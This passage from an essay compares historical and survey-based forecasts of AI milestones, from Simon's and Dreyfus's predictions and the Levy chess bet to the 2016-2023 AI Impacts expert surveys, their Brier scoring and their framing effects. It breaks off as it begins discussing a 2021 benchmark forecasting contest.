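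He also thought people still had an advantage in flexible problem-solving, but he didn't expect this to last. He said that duplicating the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information was "not far off", and that he would be surprised if it took more than a decade. That puts his prediction at 1970 or earlier.

Simon made a broader forecast in the same essay, writing that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in organizations in "much less than twenty-five years". Organizations include factories, warehouses and repair shops, so the forecast covers the work of eyes, hands and legs as well as brains. It is consistent with his remark about the order only if "much further" means about a decade further. He expected machines to do the brain's work by 1970 and all the physical work before 1985.

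Both dates were much too soon. Langlois wrote in 2002 that whether computers had duplicated human problem-solving yet depended on what counts as duplicating it. Even if today's language models count, they reached that point in the 2020s, for an error of at least +50 years. Machines still can't perform every function in an organization, so the error on the forecast that they would is more than +41 years at the end of 2026 and growing.

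So far, the minimum error in Simon's forecast for physical work is smaller than the error in his forecast for reasoning, because he knew physical work was harder and allowed about fifteen more years for it. If problem-solving counts as met in 2020, the two errors will be equal only if machines are first able to do every job in an organization in 2035. They will probably take longer, which would make his error on physical work the larger one. The order in which machines gain the two abilities does not by itself show which forecast was further off.

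Simon's 1960 essay shows that he didn't think perception was easy to build. He thought engineers could build a reasoner without it, and that the reasoner was nearly finished. This doesn't fit the common explanation that AI's founders were overoptimistic because they took perception for granted. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Simon saying that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognize your mother. She reads this, fairly, as setting unconscious perception aside.

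Simon was right that manual skills were harder for machines than logic, but he classed far too many problems as logic, a mistake that goes back to the banquet speech. There he treated chess and executive judgment as the same kind of problem, so that progress on chess would be progress on both. If executive judgment instead requires common sense about an open domain, a chess program is of very little use in predicting when machines will have that judgment.

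Langlois nevertheless thinks the essay's predictions about work have held up very well. Simon distinguished what machines could do from what companies would use them for. His example was a computer a thousand times as fast as a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times as fast as a stenographer at dictation. Companies would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, although the computer is better at both jobs. By the same reasoning, machines might take over investment decisions and leave executives to deal with employees' grievances.

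Physical work can also be automated by making the surroundings predictable, which is cheaper than building a flexible machine. Simon pointed out that one can adapt the organism to the environment or the environment to the organism. Langlois gives the example of railroad companies, which laid track instead of building a locomotive that could climb. Simon expected people to move out of routine maintenance and the assembly work that machines hadn't yet taken over, and into design, management and personal service, where surprises are common. This forecast could succeed even though his dates were wrong, because it depends on which tasks machines do relatively well, not on when they can do all of them.

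### Language, vision and speech

Forecasts outside games and mathematics were also too hopeful, with one exception.

After a public demonstration of machine translation in 1954, Léon Dostert of Georgetown University predicted useful systems in three to five years. Free web translators became common around 2006, and translation improved sharply again around 2016.

In 1966 Seymour Papert planned for a group at MIT to build a large part of a visual system over the summer. Programs that could reliably name objects in photographs appeared around 2012.

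In 1971, ARPA, the US defense research agency, set a five-year goal of building a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy program met the goal in 1976, but only for sentences that followed a restricted grammar.

In 1964, Arthur Samuel, who wrote the first successful checkers program, published predictions for 1984. He reviewed them in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983) and found that most of those about computers in general had come true, including small personal machines that could also reach large central databases. But he wrote that he had "completely missed the mark" on AI. He had expected computers to learn from experience and to converse freely with their users, and he thought neither was much closer in 1983 than when he made the forecast. If the chatbots of 2022 count as conversing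 freely, that prediction came true 38 years late.

Samuel blamed the delay partly on deadlines like ARPA's. He had objected to the five-year schedule for speech because he thought the research clearly needed ten, and he recalled an earlier crash program in translation that got "exactly nowhere". But such targets produce a good forecasting record, because a sponsor who wants results in five years will choose something that researchers can do in that time.

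### Dreyfus's four areas

Dreyfus wrote his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Shaw had also worked. He thought AI kept going through early success, bold claims and then unexpected difficulty. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Two years before the deadline, no program could yet play decent amateur chess. Their logic program had used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems from a standard text. Hao Wang's program, which didn't use heuristics, had proved all 52 in under five minutes.

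People usually remember Dreyfus for saying what computers couldn't do, but he also said what they could. He divided intelligent activities into four areas:

| Area | Games | Other examples | Can a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Association | Naming a country that starts with the last letter of the previous one | Word-for-word translation | Yes |
| II. Non-formal | Riddles | Translation that depends on context; recognizing varied and distorted patterns | No |
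| III. Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, nim, checkers | Proofs in decidable mathematics; reading a typed page | Yes |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, Go | Proofs in undecidable mathematics; finding complex patterns in noise | Only to a small extent |

Dreyfus divided tasks differently from Moravec. He listed reading a typed page, a perceptual task, with checkers among the things computers could do, and said they could barely play chess, the standard example of reasoning that is easy for computers.

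He considered everyday activities out of reach because there is no complete list of the facts relevant to them. Someone betting on a horse normally looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally the result depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. A person can keep such possibilities at the edge of attention. A program, he argued, must either check every possibility and never finish, or leave some out and sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

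Chess has a complete set of rules, so in principle a computer could work out every line of play. In practice there are far too many, so a program has to judge positions without playing them out. Dreyfus thought this brought back the problem of context. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, and whether a capture allows a forced mate, and some of those factors depend on which pieces are in danger. A program would play crudely if it ignored these connections, but its reasoning would become circular if it followed them all.

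Deep Blue showed that Dreyfus had underestimated search. A crude evaluation is good enough if the program looks at enough positions. Dreyfus had partly recognized this, since he thought a human player who could use a machine to count out alternatives would be a formidable opponent.

Dreyfus's claim about non-formal activities has held up less well. Digital computers now translate in context and recognize objects in all sorts of photographs. In his partial defense, Dreyfus said such tasks would need a different kind of machine. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wondered about a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities, and whose separate components had no easily described function. That describes a neural network reasonably well, but neural networks run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had ruled out.

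Dreyfus gave no dates for any area, so the error in his forecasts can't be measured in years. His ordering of the areas was partly right. Programs did well at logic and simple games first, and chess came before good translation. But Go came after object recognition, and his scheme suggests the reverse. *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog post by Stuart Armstrong, classifies Dreyfus's work as non-expert judgment supported by philosophical argument. Dreyfus was nevertheless right about the ten-year claims, which the experts got wrong.

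### Levy's bet

John McCarthy made the clearest forecast of this period at a party in August 1968, during an AI conference in Edinburgh. After losing a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, he said that a computer would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side (Levy and Newborn 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy was earning £895 a year, according to *The History of Computer Chess*.

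The stakes were equal, so McCarthy and Michie presumably thought a computer had at least an even chance of beating Levy by 1978, and Levy thought it had less. That makes the bet closer to a median forecast than most famous predictions are.

Levy won the bet. In the deciding match in Toronto he played Chess 4.7, a program that ran on one of the fastest computers of the day. The Chessprogramming wiki records that he drew the first game, won the next two and lost the fourth. He then won the fifth and the match. Levy said he had been "experimenting" in the fourth game, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Checkmate!' cried the robot*, and he extended his challenge for another ten years. Deep Thought, a Carnegie Mellon machine, beat him in a match in 1989, so McCarthy's error was +11 years.

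In 1973, Levy wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for ten more years, in a passage quoted by the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap. He was right by about a year. He also speculated that no program would earn the title of International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". By 1989, two Carnegie Mellon machines had beaten grandmasters, the rank above International Master, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Programs therefore reached that strength at least 11 years earlier than Levy expected.

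Levy was forecasting progress in a single game, chess, which he knew better than almost anyone. Chess programs improved more slowly than McCarthy had forecast but faster than Levy had expected. Levy said the lack of new ideas over two decades had influenced him, but the programs didn't need many new ideas, because faster computers could search more positions.

As late as 1984, a panel of experts at a computing conference disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player. A computer did so in 1997.

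### Hofstadter on chess, and the surprise at Go

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ended a chapter on AI with ten questions and speculations. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He guessed not, because any program that could do so would be generally intelligent, and might reply to an invitation to play with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

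Hofstadter predicted the order in which machines would acquire abilities, rather than the dates. He thought chess at the highest level needed general intelligence, so a machine would acquire both together. Deep Blue reached that level but couldn't talk about anything. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, complained that it couldn't even answer a question like "What is checkmate?"

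Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, discussed Hofstadter's prediction about chess after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match, in 1996. Davis considered the prediction already disproved, since the machine could beat almost anyone, but he thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. He lost the rematch the following year. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and he still thought that a reasoner who can abstract has far greater abilities than one who can't. That may well be true, but it is a different claim from the one Hofstadter made about chess.

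In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that a program might need another ten years to beat top professionals without a handicap. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016.

### The forecasts together

If a forecaster gave a deadline, the table uses the latest date they allowed, and if they said "not before", it uses the earliest. A forecast of "never" has no numerical error, but the table counts the milestone as early if a machine met it.

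| Domain | Forecast | Date given | Year met | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | +30 |
| Formal | Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996, on a generous reading | +29 |
| Formal | Gelernter, 1960: interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | After 1965 | More than +2 |
| Formal | McCarthy and Michie, 1968: program beats Levy in a match | 1978 | 1989 | +11 |
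| Formal | Levy, 1973: program as strong as an International Master | 2000 or later | By 1989 | −11 or earlier |
| Formal | Hofstadter, 1979: pure chess program can beat anyone | Never | 1997 | Early |
| Formal | Coulom, 2014: program beats top Go professionals | About 2024 | 2016 | About −8 |
| Language | Dostert, 1954: useful machine translation | 1957–1959 | About 2006–2016 | About +47 to +59 |
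| Language | Samuel, 1964: free conversation with computers | 1984 | About 2022 | About +38 |
| Language | Dreyfus, 1965: digital computer translates in context | Never | About 2016 | Early |
| Perception | Papert, 1966: large part of a visual system | 1966 | About 2012 | About +46 |
| Perception | Dreyfus, 1965: digital computer recognizes varied patterns | Never | About 2012 | Early |
| Perception | ARPA, 1971: limited understanding of speech | 1976 | 1976 | 0 |
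| General | Simon, 1960: brain's problem-solving duplicated | 1970 | 2020s at the earliest | At least +50 |
| General | Simon, 1960: machines able to fill every function in organizations | Before 1985 | Unmet in 2026 | More than +41 |

Milestones in formal tasks, language and perception came later than the founders forecast. Machines met only one target on time, ARPA's, which was narrow. The milestones that came earlier than predicted had been forecast by sceptics or, in the case of Go, by an expert writing two years before the event.

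A champion chess program came later than Simon predicted but earlier than Hofstadter did, and the same was true of object recognition for Papert and Dreyfus. In these forecasts, the forecaster is a better predictor than the type of task of whether a milestone came earlier or later than forecast. That counts against the common account, in which formal milestones come early and the rest come late.

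The weaker claim, that formal milestones came closer to their forecast dates, has some support. Chess and the theorem were about 30 years late, while vision, conversation and translation were roughly 40 to 60 years late. Simon's forecasts fit this pattern, since his errors on general problem-solving and physical work are already larger than his error on chess. But he chose the ten-year horizon for chess and the longer one for organizations, and there is no agreed date for when a machine could first hold a conversation or translate well. These choices of horizon and date could easily account for a difference of ten or twenty years. The table also has no forecast about manipulation alone. Moravec's forecasts for household robots were also too early, but he made them in a different decade.

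### What famous quotations can show

A few well-documented quotations can refute a general claim. Simon and Newell's prediction, for example, refutes the claim that experts always expected chess to take longer than it did. Simon's essay also shows that a forecaster can know that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning and still be badly wrong about when reasoning will be automated.

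We can't infer what most researchers expected from these predictions, because people collected them for other reasons. Dreyfus was looking for rash promises and found plenty. Yet he also quotes Newell writing in 1955 that the mechanisms proposed for chess were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. Two years later Newell endorsed the ten-year forecast. Quoting only that forecast gives him an error of +30 years and leaves out his 1955 statement, which made no forecast at all.

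Accurate predictions are also less fun to repeat. Samuel's forecasts about personal computers and databases were mostly right, but hardly anyone cites them as evidence that computer scientists predict well.

The form of a forecast also limits how it can be wrong. In 1957 a forecast of "within ten years" could be too cautious by at most ten years, but it could be too optimistic by any amount. Someone who says "never" can be wrong only if the milestone arrives. A reader of *AI prediction case study 2* made a similar point about Dreyfus, that "never" is testable but "ever" isn't. So part of the contrast between founders and sceptics would appear even if both groups forecast equally well.

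The rows aren't independent. Five of the seven formal forecasts are about chess or Go, and two of those five depend on the same 1997 match. Chess attracted forecasts because it was famous and easy to score. Physical tasks such as picking up a cup had no comparable public contest, so nobody made a famous bet on them.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Dreyfus's criticism. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and bad at predicting timelines. The founders' dates fit that conclusion, but five predictions chosen for their fame can't establish how often experts are overconfident. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, asked whether a history of hype should make us adjust forecasts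 today. To answer that for different types of task, we would want forecasts collected before the results were known, from many people answering the same questions, as in the 2016 expert survey.

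## Expert surveys that dated each task separately

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, asked researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do each of 32 tasks. The tasks included games, mathematics, translation, laundry and running. About a fifth of those contacted, 352 people, took part. Nobody picked these forecasts because they had turned out badly, so they are a much fairer test of the common account than famous quotations are.

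### The 2016 questions

Each researcher dated only four tasks, which works out to about 44 people per task. The tasks were assigned at random, so the people who gave dates for laundry should be much like those who gave dates for mathematics.

Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to.

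AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording of every task and the median answers. The table shows ten of the tasks. The last column comes from the people who answered in the second format.

| Task | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 90% |
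| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players, given video of the screen | 2 | 5 | 10 | 70% |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 55% |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2 | 7 | 15 | 25% |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 5 | 10 | 15 | 57.5% |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30% |
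| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27.5% |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 10 | 30 | 50 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard undergraduate mathematics contest | 15 | 35 | 55 | 5% |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 10 | 50 | 90 | 5% |

These researchers expected a robot to fold laundry about thirty years before a machine could match the best Putnam entrants, which is the reverse of Moravec's order. Moravec had published his remark 28 years before the survey, and most of them had probably heard some version of it. The comparison is a little uneven because the laundry robot only had to equal an ordinary employee, while the mathematics program had to equal the best young mathematicians in North America, but thirty years is still a big gap.

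### How well the forecasts scored

In early 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Patrick Levermore assessed which of the 32 tasks had been feasible after five and a half years. A task is feasible if a lab could finish it within a year, so he checked whether anyone had publicly done each one by February 2023. Levermore (2023) judged that machines had met 10 of the milestones and estimated that the experts had expected about 9.

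He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, with 1 for a milestone that was met and 0 for one that wasn't. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts had given dates for only three probabilities, so he rounded down to the last one whose date had passed, and used 10% if none had. The experts' score then works out as follows:

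- 24 tasks had a forecast of 10%, and machines had met 6 of them: 6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² = 5.04.
- 7 tasks had a forecast of 50%, which costs the same whatever happens: 7 × 0.5² = 1.75.
- Poker had a forecast of 90%, and a machine had met it: 0.1² = 0.01.

The total is 6.80, and 6.80 / 32 = 0.21.

Levermore compared this score with what altered forecasts would have earned. It would have been about 0.27 if the experts had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long, so the overall pace they predicted was about right. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, so that laundry might get the dates for poker, and the score rose to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest.

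The evidence that the experts knew which milestones machines would meet is very slight. The figure of 0.31 comes from a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. A forecaster who expected nine milestones to be met but had no idea which ones would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. Rounding down treats the experts unfairly, so they probably knew a bit more than this suggests. But machines had met only four of the eight tasks the experts gave at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. If the ten successes had been spread at random, four or more would have been among those eight about a fifth of the time.

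The blogger Scott Alexander graded the same list separately in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), estimating the year in which machines met each milestone, and was more impressed. By his count, the experts had put six milestones too late and six too early, and only one milestone they were 90% sure of, Angry Birds, had failed to happen. Their median date for the history essay was 2023, the year he thought machines managed it.

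### Which tasks came early

The table sorts all 32 tasks by type to test whether Levermore's verdicts fit the common account, in which formal tasks are early and the rest are late. A task counted as "due" if its median forecast fell within five and a half years of the survey.

| Type of task | Tasks | Due | Due and met | Met before they were due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mathematics, programs and equations | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
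| Perception | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Language | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Speech and music production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robots | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **32** | **8** | **4** | **6** |

Machines had done four of the eight tasks that were due. They had won at poker, grouped images of unfamiliar objects, learned to sort very long lists, and answered factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. They had not managed laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds, or beating novices at half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice.

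The six that came early were:

- writing simple Python programs
- transcribing speech in noisy places
- turning a short video into a 3D model good enough to show the scene from a new angle
- answering open-ended questions whose answers are easy to look up
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining a game-playing machine's moves to a layperson

Five of these six tasks involve language or perception, which should come late according to the common account, and none is a game. Levermore concluded that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts expected, while game playing and robotics had progressed more slowly. The common account was right about laundry and Python but wrong about most of the other tasks.

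The forecasts for games did badly partly because the survey limited how much the AI could practice. By 2016 a DeepMind program could already beat professional testers at 47% of Atari games after hundreds of hours of play, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, so the survey had to ask for something harder. Its Go task was to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million against itself.

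Five tasks limited how much material a machine could learn from: the Go task, the 20-minute Atari task, playing a random computer game after ten minutes, recognizing an object after seeing one picture of it, and translating an unknown language from a single document. Machines had achieved none of them by February 2023. This is weak evidence, because only the Atari task was forecast to be achieved by then, but it fits Erdil's view that machines rely on having more data than people do.

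### How much depends on the wording

Levermore changed two of his verdicts after readers objected. In an earlier copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, he counted StarCraft as met and explaining a game as unmet, which gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19. Reversing both verdicts left the number of tasks counted as met at ten but made the score worse. The experts' forecast for explaining a game was 10%, so counting it as met raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. Their forecast for StarCraft was 50%, so its squared error was 0.25 under either verdict.

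The verdict on the StarCraft forecast depends on how the survey worded the task. By 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, so if the task had been to play better than almost anyone, it would have been achieved two years earlier than forecast. But the survey's task was to beat the best players at least half the time, using only video of the screen. AlphaStar couldn't reliably beat the champions, and it didn't work from the screen's pixels. It also played under limits on how fast it could act, which the survey didn't require, and it might have won more often without them.

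The Python task has the opposite problem. Under the survey's terms, the system gets only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, but language models had read many copies of standard sorting programs during training. Levermore thought the restriction applied only to what the user supplies, and counted the task as met. If it also applied to training, no ordinary language model would qualify, however well it programs.

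Levermore and Alexander disagreed about the history essay. In February 2023 Levermore couldn't find an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and one teacher had graded two ChatGPT essays below average. Alexander counted the task as met that year. The disagreement matters little because the median forecast for the task was 2023.

Angry Birds is harder to interpret. The experts were more confident about it than about almost any other task, but six and a half years later no program had beaten the best players. The game is simple and has a clear score, and a well-funded lab could very likely have built a program to win it, but few people at such labs cared about Angry Birds by then. The task may have been feasible for years under the survey's definition. Levermore counted only what labs had publicly done, which he acknowledged would make his count too low. The same problem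 could affect the Atari task, so the three missed games are weaker evidence against the common account than they seem, though they are not evidence for it.

### Ten years on

Machines had not completed the survey's mathematics tasks by 2023, and nobody had expected them to. By the end of 2026, the forecasts for these tasks had the largest errors in the survey.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026)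 reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release.

Any top journal would publish either result, but the survey task also required the machine to come up with such theorems itself and prove them "routinely and autonomously". Erdős and Bernhard Riemann came up with these two, just as Herbert Robbins came up with the one that a program proved in 1996. Alpöge also guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, although he said Claude far outpaced him near the end. On a generous reading, machines met the milestone in 2026 and the forecast error is 2026 − 2066 = −40 years. On a strict reading, the milestone may still be unmet, but it would be late only if it stayed unmet for another forty years.

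The Putnam is easier to judge. Its problems have known solutions, and people solve them in an afternoon. An AI that can settle research problems that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades can almost certainly do as well as the best entrants. If so, the forecast was at least 25 years too late.

The laundry task is still unmet. DeGeurin reported in December 2026 that robots were only then learning to fold a towel, whereas a clothing store employee has to fold shirts and trousers quickly. The median forecast was 2021.5, so the error is more than +5 years and growing. The LEGO task is very probably unmet too. It requires a robot with ordinary hands to assemble any set, including sets with thousands of small parts that must be pressed together precisely, which takes more dexterity than folding a towel.

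The table combines these with the years Alexander estimated for the earlier milestones. For the games and telephone banking, the lower bound depends only on Levermore being right that nobody had managed them by February 2023.

| Type | Task | Median forecast | Met | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 0 |
| Game | Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by February 2023 | At least +3 |
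| Game | StarCraft from video of the screen | 2021 | Not by February 2023 | At least +2 |
| Game | Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | Not by February 2023 | At least +2 |
| Formal | Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2022 | +1 |
| Formal | Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | −5 |
| Formal | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | By 2026, almost certainly | −25 or earlier |
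| Formal | Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2026, on a generous reading | −40 |
| Perception | Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020.5 | 2021 | +0.5 |
| Perception | Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2021 | −5 |
| Perception | Transcribe speech in noise | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Language | Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2022 | +1 |
| Language | Telephone banking | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | At least +1 |
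| Language | High-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 0 |
| Language | Open-ended questions, unsettled questions, explaining a game (three tasks) | 2026 | 2022 | −4 each |
| Manipulation | Fold laundry | 2021.5 | Unmet | More than +5 |
| Manipulation | Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | Unmet, very probably | Just above 0 |

The forecasts for mathematics and laundry fit the common account. The experts gave laundry a 55% chance of being achieved within ten years and the Putnam 5%, and they were wrong about both. The forecasts for games still don't fit, and language and perception tasks came early or about on time more often than late. It is more accurate to say that AI progressed faster than the experts expected on computer tasks with plenty of data to learn from, and slower on manual tasks.

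Whether a task was achieved earlier or later than forecast is more informative than the size of the error, since the theorem task could be forty years early only because the experts had predicted it would take fifty.

Nine of the tasks that were unmet in 2023 had a median forecast of exactly ten years, so their dates arrived in 2026. Besides LEGO, these include the 5 km race, the Top 40 song and a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. Judging any of them now would change little, because the error is between −3 and 0 years if a machine managed the task between February 2023 and the end of 2026, and barely above 0 if none has. The race may still be worth watching, because if a shortage of data is what holds robots back, as Goldberg thinks, running should come well before LEGO.

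The ten-year probabilities from the second half of the respondents can now be checked too. Added up, they imply about 13 milestones by 2026. Levermore had counted 10 by early 2023. The essay, the Putnam and the theorems would make 13, not counting other tasks that machines have managed since. So the experts may have been close to right about the number of milestones, or a little too cautious, while being badly wrong about some individual ones.

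### What later surveys changed

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, with the same wording for all 32 tasks. Another group of researchers had run a survey in 2019, but they changed many of the questions, so its answers can't extend the task-by-task record. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median respondent to the 2019 survey gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do almost everything people can.

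The 2022 survey got 738 responses, mostly from people who hadn't taken part in 2016. Its forecasts were much less accurate than the first survey's. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent expected a machine capable of winning the World Series of Poker in 2027. According to Alexander, machines learned to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python in 2021, but the respondents expected both in 2025.

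Perhaps people assumed that a question about the future couldn't be about something that had already happened. Alexander checked this with five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had no reason to suspect a trick in these questions, and they expected the tasks to take four to ten years. He also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which respondents expected machines to manage the tasks and the order in which machines did. The task they expected first was still Angry Birds.

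Alexander thinks people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds right for how hard the task seems. A task that seems moderately hard gets six years, whether you ask in 2016 or in 2022. If it then happens in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although both groups reasoned in the same way. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the typical task's median date moved about three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept giving the same date.

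The types of task moved very differently:

- **Games** slipped by a median of six years, so in 2022 they seemed no closer than they had in 2016. Poker slipped by eight.
- **Robots** slipped too, by 5.5 years for laundry, six for the race and one for LEGO.
- **Mathematics** moved much closer. The date for publishable theorems came forward by 29 years, to 2037, and the Putnam by 24 years, to 2027.

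The respondents had thus corrected most of the error in their Putnam forecasts before machines could do the task. This improvement is easy to miss if one looks only at their embarrassing answers about poker.

The 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT and reached many more people, with 2,778 responses and around 250 estimates per task. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. The average change was one year. For most of the 18 tasks they also compared with 2016, the new date was still later than the original.

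The forecast for a bestselling novel moved the most. AI Impacts noted that the expected wait had more than halved, which put the date around 2030. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average wait, excluding the most extreme answers, fell by about six years for the bestseller, five for questions with no settled answer, and three and a half for the race. The forecasts for laundry and LEGO hardly changed.

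Forecasts for theorem-proving didn't change either. ChatGPT had led researchers to expect good machine writing sooner, but not good mathematics. They expected machines to write a bestselling novel twenty years before proving publishable theorems or solving a long-standing open problem, both of which they expected around 2050. The first solutions to famous problems came less than three years after the survey. Experts have underestimated the pace of progress in other recent forecasts as well, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

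Grace and colleagues fitted each person's three answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that allows only waiting times above zero, and then averaged the curves. This is sensible for a task that lies ahead, but the combined forecast has to place every task, including ones like poker, at least slightly in the future, even if all the respondents know that a machine has already done it.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon".

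### How the format changes the dates

The biggest reason to be cautious about all these medians is that people give different forecasts when the same question is put differently. In 2016, respondents who gave years expected a 50% chance of a Top 40 song within ten years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 27.5%. If both groups had the same beliefs, the second figure should have been 50%.

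The first format implies at least an even chance within ten years for 28 of the 32 tasks, and the second for only 16. Levermore sampled ten tasks and found that the probability format gave a later forecast for five, the same for three and an earlier one for two. The effect isn't uniform, but it can make a late milestone look early. One half of the respondents forecast the Top 40 song for 2026, and the other half forecast it for 2036.

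The questions about AI in general show a larger effect. The 2016 survey asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The answers should be close, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. In 2023 they were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart. In 2016 people also put a 50% chance of automating AI researchers fifty years away, ten years later than a 50% chance of automating everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists these framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

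One explanation is that many respondents had no settled opinion. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when machines would surpass people at everything. Their expertise was in building AI systems, which doesn't make them experts at predicting when other people's systems will work. The 2016 samples were also small, with only about 22 respondents per task in each format, so the gap between a median of five years and one of seven could easily be chance.

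Both question formats put laundry well before mathematics. Researchers surveyed in 2016 who gave years expected machines to fold laundry 29.5 years before they could match the best young mathematicians on the Putnam, and those who gave probabilities thought laundry was eleven times as likely within a decade. In fact, machines reached that level in mathematics first.

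## Forecasting contests and benchmark scores, 2021 to 2026

Entrants in forecasting contests usually predict how well machines will do by a fixed date, whereas respondents to the expert surveys estimated when machines would manage a task. Most contests use a *benchmark*, a standard set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, so the organizers can grade the forecasts within a few years. Comparing the actual score with the median forecast shows whether progress was faster or slower than expected, but not by how many years. If the score is above the median, progress was faster than expected and milestones along the way came early.

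### Four benchmarks in one contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI system would have on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025:

- **MATH:** problems from mathematics competitions, which Steinhardt's own group had collected
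- **MMLU:** multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high school to professional level
- **Something Something v2:** short videos in which a program has to recognize what is happening
- **Robust CIFAR-10:** small pictures that someone has altered slightly in order to fool the program

The same people therefore forecast mathematics, general knowledge and perception at the same time. The table shows their forecasts for June 2022.

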